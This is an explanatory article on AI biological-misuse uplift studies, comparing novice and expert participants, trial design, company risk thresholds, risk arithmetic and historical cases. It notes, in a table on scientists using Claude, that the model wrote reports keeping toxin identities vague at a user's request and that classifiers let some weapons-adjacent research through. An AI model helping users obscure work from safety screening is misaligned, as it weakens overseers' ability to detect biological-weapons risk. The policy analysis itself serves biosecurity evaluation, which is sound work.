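# Novice and expert participants in studies of AI misuse uplift

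## What uplift studies measure and whom they test

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do at a task linked to misuse with an AI model than with only the resources they already have, usually the internet. Researchers call this gain "uplift". Most of these studies concern biology, where the fear is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies use the results, along with other tests, to decide which safeguards a new model needs.

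Uplift depends on who takes part. A model that explains a basic laboratory technique could help a history graduate a great deal but a professional virologist not at all. The virologist could benefit from a model that spots a subtle flaw in a research plan, though that could be of no use to the graduate. The choice of participants therefore largely determines which danger a study can detect.

### The parts of a study

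Uplift studies are designed like drug trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to one of two arms. Participants in the control arm can use the internet and what they already know, while those in the AI arm can also use the model. Everyone gets the same task, and graders score the results against a fixed rubric, ideally without knowing which arm each answer came from. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, because if people chose their own arm, the more motivated and technically able might end up in the AI arm, and researchers would mistake their ability for an effect of the model.

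It helps to write the quantity down. Give each person $i$ two possible scores on a task, $Y_i(1)$ with the model and $Y_i(0)$ without it. Nobody can observe both, since a person who has done the task once comes to it differently the second time. But if chance alone decides the arms, the gap between their average scores estimates the average gain across the group $G$ from which the researchers drew them:

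$$U(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G}\left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right]$$

Uplift is defined for a particular group $G$, so the same model and task can yield different uplift for different groups. $Y_i(0)$ is usually not zero, because it reflects everything the person knows and can look up. When the outcome is pass or fail, the averages are success rates. The risk difference is the AI arm's rate minus the control arm's rate, and the risk ratio is the AI arm's rate divided by the control arm's rate. For example, success rates of 20% in the control arm and 30% in the AI arm give a risk difference of ten percentage points and a risk ratio of 1.5.

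Uplift studies use internet access as the baseline because a model can contain a lot of dangerous information without adding any danger. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) makes this argument. Testers had already shown that GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time, would share information relevant to biological threats if prompted in the right way. That didn't establish that the model made anyone more dangerous, because much of the same material is on the web. OpenAI found detailed methods and troubleshooting advice with a short search, and more of it than the company had expected. If the control group had no resources, a model that merely repeated the top search results would look dangerous.

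Researchers who use an internet-only control group must decide what counts as "the internet". In its 2024 trial, OpenAI disqualified any control participant who used generative AI, including the AI features in search engines. This rule keeps the two groups distinct but makes the comparison somewhat less realistic, because a person planning harm in 2026 can also use older models and free ones. The gain over an AI-free web may therefore overstate what any single new release adds.

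Participants in the AI arm get access to the model and may use it or ignore it. Some of OpenAI's participants never sent it a message, while others used no other source. OpenAI let them choose, reasoning that a real attacker might also wrongly dismiss the tool. The measured uplift is therefore the effect of having access to the model, and it depends partly on how skillfully participants use it. Studies use people, even though automated tests are much cheaper, mainly because a person rephrases bad questions, catches some of the model's errors and follows up. To draw out more of what the model could do, OpenAI trained its participants in prompting and gave the experts in the AI arm a helpful-only model, a version that answers without refusing.

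Written tasks don't test whether people can do the physical work. Researchers distinguish in silico tasks, which people do on a computer or on paper, from wet-lab tasks, which they do by hand in a biology laboratory. OpenAI's tasks were all in silico, and the company acknowledged that information alone does not produce a weapon. A person can write a good plan but lack the tacit knowledge to carry it out, meaning know-how that comes with practice and is hard to put into instructions.

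Some assessments of "uplift" have no control arm. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the safety document a company publishes with a release) describes exercises in which experts develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help and then rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and a 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer. The baseline is still the internet, but raters must judge for themselves what a search would have found. Such ratings can be informative, but they are opinions about a gain that a randomised trial would measure.

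### Lowering barriers and raising the ceiling

The disagreement over whom to recruit comes from two hypotheses about the danger. The barrier-lowering hypothesis is that AI mainly lets untrained people do what only trained people could do before. The ceiling-raising hypothesis is that AI mainly lets skilled people do more than they could before, or do new things.

The distinction between novices and experts in this field goes back to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, a 2023 article in which the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink classified AI tools by whom they would help. He expected large language models such as GPT-4 mainly to lower barriers to misuse, because they supply knowledge whose absence had hampered earlier weapons efforts and would eventually coach non-experts through laboratory work. Scientists use biological design tools, which are trained on biological data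 such as protein sequences, to design molecules with chosen properties. Sandbrink expected these tools to increase what already sophisticated people could do, possibly allowing them to create pathogens worse than any yet seen. He also warned that combining language models with design tools could raise the maximum possible harm and make it achievable by many more people.

Citing Sandbrink and a 2023 paper by Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose, OpenAI divided the risk into "increased access" to information about known threats and "increased novelty", which concerns threats that do not exist yet. The 2024 trial studied access because OpenAI reasoned that the systems of the time were strongest at combining existing text, and that help with new threats was unlikely to come before faster access to information on known ones.

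These divisions overlap but are not the same, because Sandbrink classified tools, OpenAI classified threats, and the two hypotheses concern different groups of people. A trained virologist who uses a model to reproduce a known agent faster has benefited from it without creating a novel threat. OpenAI's trial gave experts tasks about known threats, so a gain among them would be evidence that skilled people can do more, but little evidence about whether they can do something new.

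The distinction between general-purpose language models and specialised design tools has blurred. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, a general-purpose language model, on a challenge in modelling and designing RNA sequences, and compared its scores with those of 57 people at the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. In 2023, that work was done with a specialised design tool. When one model can both tutor a beginner and help design sequences, the type of tool is no longer enough to tell which hypothesis applies, and the person using it matters more.

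"Ceiling" has another, unrelated meaning in the literature on these trials. A ceiling effect occurs when a task is so easy for a group that nearly everyone succeeds with or without AI. If the control arm already averages 9.5 out of 10, AI can raise the average by at most half a point. (A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails in both arms.) A ceiling effect is a flaw in the measurement, whereas the ceiling-raising hypothesis is a claim about what skilled people can achieve. The flaw can hide evidence for the hypothesis, because experts given a task they could already do will show little or no uplift, even if the model would have helped them a lot with a harder one.

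### Novices, students, generalists and specialists

Each research team draws its own line between novices and experts. OpenAI recruited students and experts. For a randomised laboratory trial published in 2026, the research organisation Active Site sought people with almost no laboratory experience. Anthropic has mostly worked with biologists who hold doctorates but have no background in weapons, and has compared them with specialists.

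| Group | Where the line falls | Who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Minimal laboratory experience | Active Site |
| Student-level participant | At least one university course in biology | OpenAI |
| PhD-level generalist | Doctorate in biology, no specialist or weapons background in the task | Anthropic |
| Specialist | Deep experience in the exact area of the task | Anthropic |

The labels are less precise than they look in the table. OpenAI's students needed at least one biology course, but they turned out more educated and experienced than the company had expected, with a median age of 25, so it declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general. Its experts had doctorates and professional wet-lab experience, but each of the five tasks dealt with a different agent and process, so few of them, if any, can have been specialists in all five, which puts them closer to the generalists.

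Who counts as a generalist or a specialist also depends on the task. In one exercise that Anthropic describes, teams planned how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Plant pathologists counted as specialists and microbiologists with doctorates as generalists. If the exercise had been about bacteria, some of them would have been in the other group.

Participants in these studies stand in for would-be attackers. For its trial, OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. This screening is sensible, but it means the participants resemble attackers in education at most. The trial cannot reproduce an attacker's motive, patience or willingness to break rules.

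### The same split in company thresholds

AI companies' own policies also distinguish novices from experts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of commitments on catastrophic risk, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic, a model meets the CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy weapons of known kinds with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The matching study participant is a novice or a student, such as a physics graduate with no biology lab experience.

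CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model meets it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle to developing them. Anthropic explains that, with such a model, a well-resourced team could get from design to deployment without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. Studies of CB-2 should therefore test PhD-level generalists who have time and support, and compare their work with what specialists produce.

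Although CB-2 is about new weapons, its wording describes lowering a barrier, though a much higher one, so that competent scientists can do what only the very best could do before. A model that helped the very best scientists exceed their own limits would fit the ceiling-raising hypothesis more exactly, and the definition does not plainly cover that case. The wording is recent, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records an updated threshold for novel weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted substitution for scarce expertise as a reasonable primary scenario but worried about looking only at that path.

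OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework, which has levels named High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines High, for biology, as meaningful assistance to "novice actors with basic relevant training" that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. These novices are close to OpenAI's own student-level participants. The framework's April 2025 text counts only help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. This sets the baseline before chatbots were common, which avoids the problem of a control group already exposed to AI. Under the same text, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. This is nearly identical to the ceiling-raising hypothesis, and testing it requires specialists. A model is also Critical if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole cycle of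 engineering or making a biological threat with no human involved. Uplift studies can't test this, because they measure how much a model helps human participants.

OpenAI rates its current models High for biological and chemical capabilities. In June 2025 the company expected its coming models to reach that level, and a month later it chose to treat ChatGPT agent as having reached it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate sets of biological evaluations for High and for Critical. Both models it covers, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, were rated High in this category but Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra before its release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release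 Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology.

Anthropic's strongest models are in a similar position, though the company has expressed more doubt about whether they reach the upper threshold, CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again decided against CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, citing the model's weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

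The newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026 together with Claude Fable 5.2. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic judged that 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have reversed it.

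The evidence on whether a model passes CB-1 is weaker than the threshold's place in the rules suggests. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be fully confident either way, and it applies the safeguards as a precaution. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision notes that the company's assessment now focuses on whether models can replace expert researchers or substantially speed them up. The only evaluations in that model's system card aimed solely at CB-1 were automated and involved no novices.

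## The case for testing novices

The first argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Few people hold a doctorate in biology, but almost anyone can use a chatbot. Suppose a tiny share of all people would kill on a huge scale if they could, and most of them fail today because they don't know how. A model that taught them could add a lot of risk even if it helped each one only slightly.

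This view has been common in writing on AI risk for years. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI assistants could give the necessary skills to "orders of magnitude more people", and so raise the risk by orders of magnitude. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly warns that AI could let terrorists mount attacks that once required a nation-state.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the fullest account in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He starts from the idea that mass killing takes both motive and ability, which rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. The disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. Amodei fears that a capable model would give the loner a virologist's skill without the reasons for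 restraint that usually accompany it.

### The arithmetic

For any group $g$, the number of successful attacks that AI adds is roughly

$$A_g = N_g \times r_g \times \Delta p_g$$

where $N_g$ is the number of people in the group, $r_g$ is the share who would attempt an attack, and $\Delta p_g$ is how much AI changes each attacker's chance of success. The last term is a form of uplift, but for real attackers attempting a real attack, which nobody can measure directly.

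The United States has about 300 million people and perhaps 200,000 biology PhDs. If one person in a million in either group would kill millions given the opportunity, there are 300 would-be attackers among the general public and 0.2 among the PhDs, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI raises a novice's chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point and an expert's by ten percentage points.

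| | Novices | Biology PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 million | 200,000 |
| Would-be attackers, at one in a million | 300 | 0.2 |
| Gain in chance of success | 0.01 points | 10 points |
| Expected added successes | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The novices add more total risk even though each expert gains a thousand times as much as each novice. Under these assumptions, if each novice gains more than about 0.07 points, novices add more risk than experts would even if AI took every expert from certain failure to certain success.

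A trial can't easily settle this question, because the gains that matter in this argument are far too small to detect. If one novice in 10,000 succeeded without AI and two in 10,000 with it, a trial would need more than 200,000 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with a few hundred participants can find a large gain among novices, but it can't rule out a small one that would still be important.

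### Who would try

The ratio of 1,500 comes entirely from the sizes of the two groups, because the example gives both the same rate of intent. If Amodei is right that people with the ability tend to lack the motive, the true ratio is higher. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his own caveat that "many terrorists are at least relatively well-educated", and some known attackers had advanced scientific training.

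Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the opposite assumption. His *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) models one narrow scenario, in which a lone person or a group of up to five tries to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model multiplies the number of people who could afford to try by their chance of succeeding in the laboratory, their chance of overcoming practical obstacles outside it, their rate of intent, the chance that the outbreak spreads, and the deaths that would follow. His central estimates for the terms that differ between groups are below. The AI figures are for a hypothetical future system that coaches people through both laboratory work and planning.

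| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Could do the laboratory work today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could do it with the AI coach | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would then overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |

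Righetti gave PhDs the highest rate of intent, partly because biologists are more likely to think of a biological attack and partly because people are more willing to try something they think they can do. The evidence for these rates is thin. Righetti based his rate for graduates, 0.03 per million per year, on several rough comparisons. One used the roughly two cases in thirty years in which someone might have pursued an epidemic weapon had one been within reach, which implied a rate of 0.01. Another used the frequency of plots to assassinate US presidents, which implied about 0.1. His range for PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3, a factor of 100.

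He also drew on a survey he ran with others, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The respondents were 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Both groups thought biology PhDs were orders of magnitude more likely than others to try. Righetti gave this little weight because some answers looked so high that he suspected people had misread the question.

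Even so, his milder assumption makes novices matter much less relative to experts. Graduates outnumber PhDs by about 133 to 1, but they are a tenth as likely to try and less than half as likely to overcome the practical obstacles. Multiplying these factors gives about five, so a one-point gain in laboratory success among graduates adds about five times as much risk as the same gain among PhDs, rather than 1,500 times as much. On these numbers, a two-point gain for graduates would add less risk than a twenty-point gain for PhDs.

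The case for testing novices still holds in Righetti's scenario because the AI coach helps them so much. By his central estimates, PhDs account for about three-quarters of expected attacks today. But people without PhDs account for nearly 90% of the attacks the coach adds, even though it also doubles the PhDs' laboratory success rate. Part of that share comes from a further assumption that people without PhDs become twice as likely to try once AI makes success more likely. Without that assumption, their share of the increase would still be over three-quarters.

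Righetti estimates that the coach would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1% (range for the second figure, 0.15% to 13%). Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% without the coach and 0.6% with it. They had read his draft first, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. More importantly, Righetti assumed the ten-point gain for graduates. His model estimates how such a gain would affect the risk if a trial found one, but it isn't evidence that AI provides that gain.

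### What would-be attackers lack

The argument also depends on a lack of knowledge being the main thing that stops untrained people. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the web is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a website can't help a person who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A good enough model could pick out the reliable sources, explain practical details that people rarely write down, and interpret results as they come in. Amodei compares this to patient technical support that walks a customer through a computer problem, but over weeks or months.

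Anthropic adds that equipment and materials have become cheaper and more standard, so the public's remaining protection depends more on would-be attackers lacking knowledge. OpenAI was more cautious, writing in 2025 that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one.

Knowledge may not be the bottleneck, though. Many of the specialists Righetti interviewed said that several imperfect layers of defence, rather than any single obstacle, prevent epidemic terrorism. Removing one layer therefore helps an attacker less when the others are strong. Sceptics especially stress the need for hands-on skill and access to equipment. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the published tests of eight AI developers and concluded that the tests barely covered either obstacle. In their view,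 the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but the possibility was hard to rule out.

Novices may also lack patience. Righetti estimates that, of the people who would spend a month on such a project, about a third would still be working on it after three months and only 8% after a year. To raise the overall success rate much, an AI system would therefore have to get results for people who would otherwise give up within three to six months, not only for the most persistent.

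Some novices might never attempt a biological attack. Transformer's 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the example of the average American mass shooter, a man in his mid-30s with no particular expertise or resources. It is not obvious that he would choose a biological weapon over a gun.

Amodei says the best objection to his view is this gap between what a model makes possible and what people would do with it. A pathogen could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men. He replies that motives can change for any reason or none, that ideologically driven terrorists spend years on their plans, and that a rare motive "only has to materialize once".

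That reply is a good reason to worry about biological attacks in general, but a weaker reason to focus on novices, since an expert's motive also only has to materialise once. The objection implies a lower rate of intent, $r$, and the reduction may be much larger for impulsive loners than for trained scientists. In the worked example, if the novices' rate of intent were only a third lower, there would be 200 would-be attackers among them instead of 300, and the two groups would add equal risk.

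On the other hand, AI might also raise the rate of intent, because more people may consider an attack if they learn that it has become feasible. A trial that measures only success would not detect this. In Righetti's model, raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% while changing nothing else keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their rate of intent to one in a million keeps them below 33,000. Doing both brings expected deaths above 100,000 a year, because the two effects multiply.

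### A gain of zero, and unequal harm

The most serious problem with the arithmetic is that if AI doesn't change a novice's chance of success at all, it makes no difference whether there are 300 would-be attackers or 300,000.

Even if a model helps a novice with most steps of a project, the novice's chance of finishing may rise only slightly or not at all. If a task has ten independent steps and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all ten is about six in a million. If a model raises the chance at every step to 40%, the chance of finishing rises to about one in 10,000. The overall gain is almost exactly the 0.01 percentage points in the worked example. But if one of the ten steps is impossible for a novice with or without AI, the gain is zero however much the model helps with the other nine.

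The gain is probably not exactly zero for everyone, though. Among millions of untrained people, some will have unusual aptitude, time or money and would narrowly fail without help. If a model helps a few of them succeed and lowers nobody's chances, the average gain is positive. The average could also be negative, if a model's confident mistakes cause more people to fail than its good advice helps succeed. Defenders of the novice view can't settle the sign of the average by pointing to the size of the population.

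Amodei answers that sceptics keep judging models by what they can do at the time. They first objected that models only repeated what a search engine could find. When models began to do more than that, sceptics objected that models couldn't help with a whole project. He expects this objection to fail too as models improve. Even if he is right, a gain that is zero today can't by itself justify today's safeguards, but the prospect of improvement is a reason to keep testing novices as new models come out.

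Attacks may also differ in how much harm they do. In the worked example, expert attacks would only need to be one and a half times as deadly as novice attacks for the two groups to add the same expected harm. Righetti's second scenario adds an AI system that also helps people discover new viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year because he assumes that the average epidemic kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

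One argument for testing novices is that a disease spreads by itself. Once an outbreak takes hold, its death toll depends much more on the pathogen than on the skill of the person who released it. With most other weapons, a less skilled attacker usually does less damage. Righetti therefore gives all three groups the same chance of causing an epidemic after a release, though his reviewers generally thought this chance differed between them.

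### Known weapons and basic training

Novices matter mostly for threats that already exist. Many of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought a lone individual, especially a non-expert, was unlikely to discover a new pandemic pathogen, since professional research groups struggle to do so. With a known agent, the scientific work is already in the literature, and a novice has to understand it and carry it out. A language model can explain that work and answer questions about it. Righetti's main estimates therefore cover the spread of existing skills and largely leave out new threats, and he describes them as probably a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

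The worst known agents are also dangerous enough to justify concern. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic noted that natural pathogens have caused some of the most damaging catastrophes in history. It argued that even a "relatively modest" increase in the chance of an attack with such a pathogen should be a high priority, because robust defences are hard to build and there may be little warning. Anthropic cited Righetti's work as preliminary evidence that AI could materially increase that chance.

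Similar reasoning explains why the first thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies concern people with basic training. Ho and Berg point out that Google DeepMind's first threshold is similar. The US government used the same idea in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which listed lower barriers for non-experts seeking such weapons among the serious risks of powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

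These thresholds have had practical consequences. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have a basic scientific education. According to *Risky Business*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology because it might help novices. OpenAI also listed help for experts as a possible route to misuse.

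Besides the size of the population, Righetti argues that AI adds the most risk among people who can't already make a weapon, because those who can don't need its help. He cites a 2024 assessment by Rose and colleagues, which estimated novices' current chance of success at 0–5% and that of highly skilled individuals at 55–75%. If those estimates are right, AI can raise the skilled group's chances by at most 25–45 percentage points, and novices' by at most 95–100. But Righetti's own model puts biology PhDs, a broader group, at only 20% in the laboratory, which leaves them much room to improve. Critics also argue that experts will be able to use a new capability before novices can, so a threshold based on novices gives a late warning.

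There is also a practical reason to test novices. According to NTI, OpenAI's research suggests that a successful attack would probably require repeated questions over weeks or months. A novice who depends on a model at every stage gives the company many chances to notice and intervene. An expert who needs one missing detail may ask a single question that looks like ordinary research. Safeguards on a model are therefore likely to work better against novices, whom the first thresholds describe, even if novices are not the most dangerous people.

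Anthropic says that consultations with biodefence experts informed its initial focus on non-experts, and acknowledges that helping non-experts is far from the only way AI could contribute to biological risk. It also says it is unsure about the characteristics and skill levels of real attackers. The thresholds cover a narrower group than the base-rate argument, since most people lack even basic scientific training. A model could reach CB-1 and still be of no use to most of the 300 million people in the worked example.

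## The case for testing experts

The main argument for testing experts first is that a new model will help skilled people before it helps unskilled ones, so a trial with skilled people gives an earlier warning. Supporters can make this argument and still accept that novices far outnumber experts. A company that tested only novices could keep releasing stronger models until a novice succeeded, and by then skilled people might have had the same help for years. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed said they worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices.

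### Why experts might gain first

A skilled user may get much more out of a model than a beginner, because they know what to ask and can often tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one. According to Transformer's summary of tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally speed up experts' research but confuse novices, because they flatter the user, leave out detail and have poor strategic judgement.

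A tiny experiment shows how much it can matter who is asking. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, used an unpublished report that he had helped write. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Nobody has yet made bacteria from mirror-image molecules, but the report argued that they could be catastrophic if released. Esvelt gave twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew of the report, an hour to predict the consequences of a release. Ten could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and two had only the web.

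The Claude users averaged 28.5 out of 100 when scored against the report's conclusions, and the web users averaged 43.5. The control arm had only two people, so that gap means very little. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36. Esvelt himself then questioned Sonnet for 15 minutes, trying not to give anything away, and the model's summary of the conversation scored 80. When he did the same with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, its summary scored 5.

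The participants had mostly accepted a mistaken claim that Sonnet made early on. Esvelt kept asking for examples and telling the model to reconsider, whether or not it had been right. He proposed that models pass through four stages. At first they can't reason about a new threat with anyone's help. Later they can do so with an expert who already knows of the threat, then with an expert who doesn't, and finally with an unskilled user.

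This evidence for testing experts is weaker than it looks. Esvelt knew the answer, and he concedes that his prompts may have revealed some of it. Sonnet also helped grade the answers, including its own summary. The trained biologists, who resemble the people most expert trials recruit, got no measurable benefit from the model. His data cover only the first two stages, and he warns that a new model could skip a stage.

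The argument also needs a reason why a difference in skill should become a difference in time. Suppose a task has difficulty $d$, a person brings skill $s$, and a model adds help $c$. The person succeeds when $s + c \geq d$. If the help grows by $g$ points a year, starting from nothing, a person with skill $s$ first succeeds after

$$t(s) = \frac{d - s}{g}$$

years, and an expert's lead over a novice is the difference in their skill divided by $g$. Take a task of difficulty 10, a PhD-level generalist with skill 7, a science graduate with 4 and a novice with 1. If models improve by one point a year, the generalist succeeds after three years, the graduate after six and the novice after nine. Someone who tested only novices would get the news six years late. If experts also draw more help out of each model, as the argument assumes, the lead is longer still.

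Fast progress shortens the lead, though. At six points a year, the generalist succeeds after six months and the novice just a year after that. A specialist with skill 10 already succeeds without the model, so her success rate can't rise. In this simple picture, the earliest signal comes from people who currently fall just short.

The picture also assumes that skill and help add together. If the model does the work and the person only follows instructions, success depends on whichever of the two is better, and the condition becomes $\max(s, c) \geq d$. The generalist and the novice then succeed at the same time, when the model alone is good enough, and testing experts gives no early warning.

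This second picture is becoming more realistic for work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a benchmark in which every AI agent tested beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at automating laboratory work. It also cites a virology troubleshooting test on which the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% of those in their own specialities correctly. An expert who is wrong more often than the model is poorly placed to correct it, although checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. Work by hand still depends on the person, so the first picture probably fits the laboratory better.

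Experts can also act on what they learn. They have hands-on skill, laboratory access and ordinary professional reasons to ask technical questions. In Righetti's model, biology PhDs are at least twice as likely as other people to get past the practical obstacles outside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues add that organised groups can pool their skills and equipment. They also note that insiders can get around an institution's checks and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the AI model less effective.

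### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Two historical cases come up repeatedly in this argument. The first is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent. People with graduate degrees led its biological programme, and Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. Its several attempts to make biological agents still failed, and the cult turned to sarin instead.

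The group had money, scientific training and a strong motive, but it could not make its biology work. An advocate of expert testing would say that such people lacked specific know-how, which a model that troubleshoots experiments could supply, while a sceptic would say that they lacked practical skill, which a model can't supply. The group's history doesn't show which explanation is right.

A model might also have helped with the attack itself. The cult had planned a more effective way of releasing the sarin, which could have killed hundreds or even thousands of people, but it never worked out how and where to do it. Transformer suggests that today's models, which are already good at some kinds of logistics, might have prevented that failure. A study that tested only laboratory skill would miss this kind of help.

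In the second case, someone mailed letters containing anthrax in the United States in 2001, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute, but he died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, a single specialist with access to a laboratory can carry out an attack. That is a reason to worry about experts, but it provides little evidence about expert uplift, because Ivins had no AI and it is hard to see what a model would have added to his decades of experience.

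Aum is the better precedent for running expert trials because its trained scientists tried and failed. They seem more like PhD-level generalists than specialists, and the cult was far too large to fit Righetti's lone-attacker scenario.

Two cases are weak evidence. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

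### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic said it knew of no other private company that had published such evidence about its own platform.

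| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, for a military research institute | Later gave editorial help with the research | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, over several weeks | Kept the user on Anthropic's weakest models |
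| How relatives of smallpox escape the immune system | Drafted an entire grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A catalogue of venom compounds, aimed at new painkillers | Helped build it, along with software to optimise the compounds | Largely did not block it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with several projects and wrote progress reports, keeping the toxins' identities vague at the user's request | Largely did not block it |

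Anthropic says all of them were working scientists. The help it describes is mostly with writing, analysis and planning, which saves a trained person time. This fits Chan and colleagues' expectation that specialists will mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

The last two rows best support the case for testing experts. Anthropic screens biology requests with a classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous ones. It designed this main classifier to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, so professionals' work on new compounds mostly went through. The company then found trained users whom the classifier was not designed to stop. It now argues that the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

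The cases can't show what the scientists intended, and Anthropic explicitly does not claim that they meant harm. It notes that most scientists in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so even the researchers may not know what their work is for.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked outside experts about the cases. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was linked to a state weapons programme. The pathogens are existing public health threats, and armies also study disease to protect their own troops. Several of the scientists were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude and had reached it through intermediaries. Koblentz thought they might have done this for secrecy, or just because they wanted the best available tools.

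The cases also do not measure uplift, since nobody knows what these scientists would have done without Claude. Anthropic thinks its weaker models gave the bird flu researcher only limited help, but it is judging its own product.

The cases also can't show whether experts are more common than novices among dangerous users. Anthropic chose the most notable examples and says they aren't typical. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search started from research institutions, so it would naturally find researchers. A novice who asked openly for a weapon would probably get a refusal and never become a case study. Since most of the five cases involve institutions or state funding, they also offer little evidence about lone insiders like the one behind the anthrax letters.

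### Objections to the early signal

One objection to testing experts is that they are fewer than novices and rarely dangerous. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Most people who have the skills don't want to use them for an attack.

A trial with biologists could warn of what novices will soon be able to do even if no biologist ever attacked anyone, so the early-signal argument doesn't depend on experts being the attackers. The objection that experts are unlikely to attack is stronger against the separate claim that experts are themselves the main threat.

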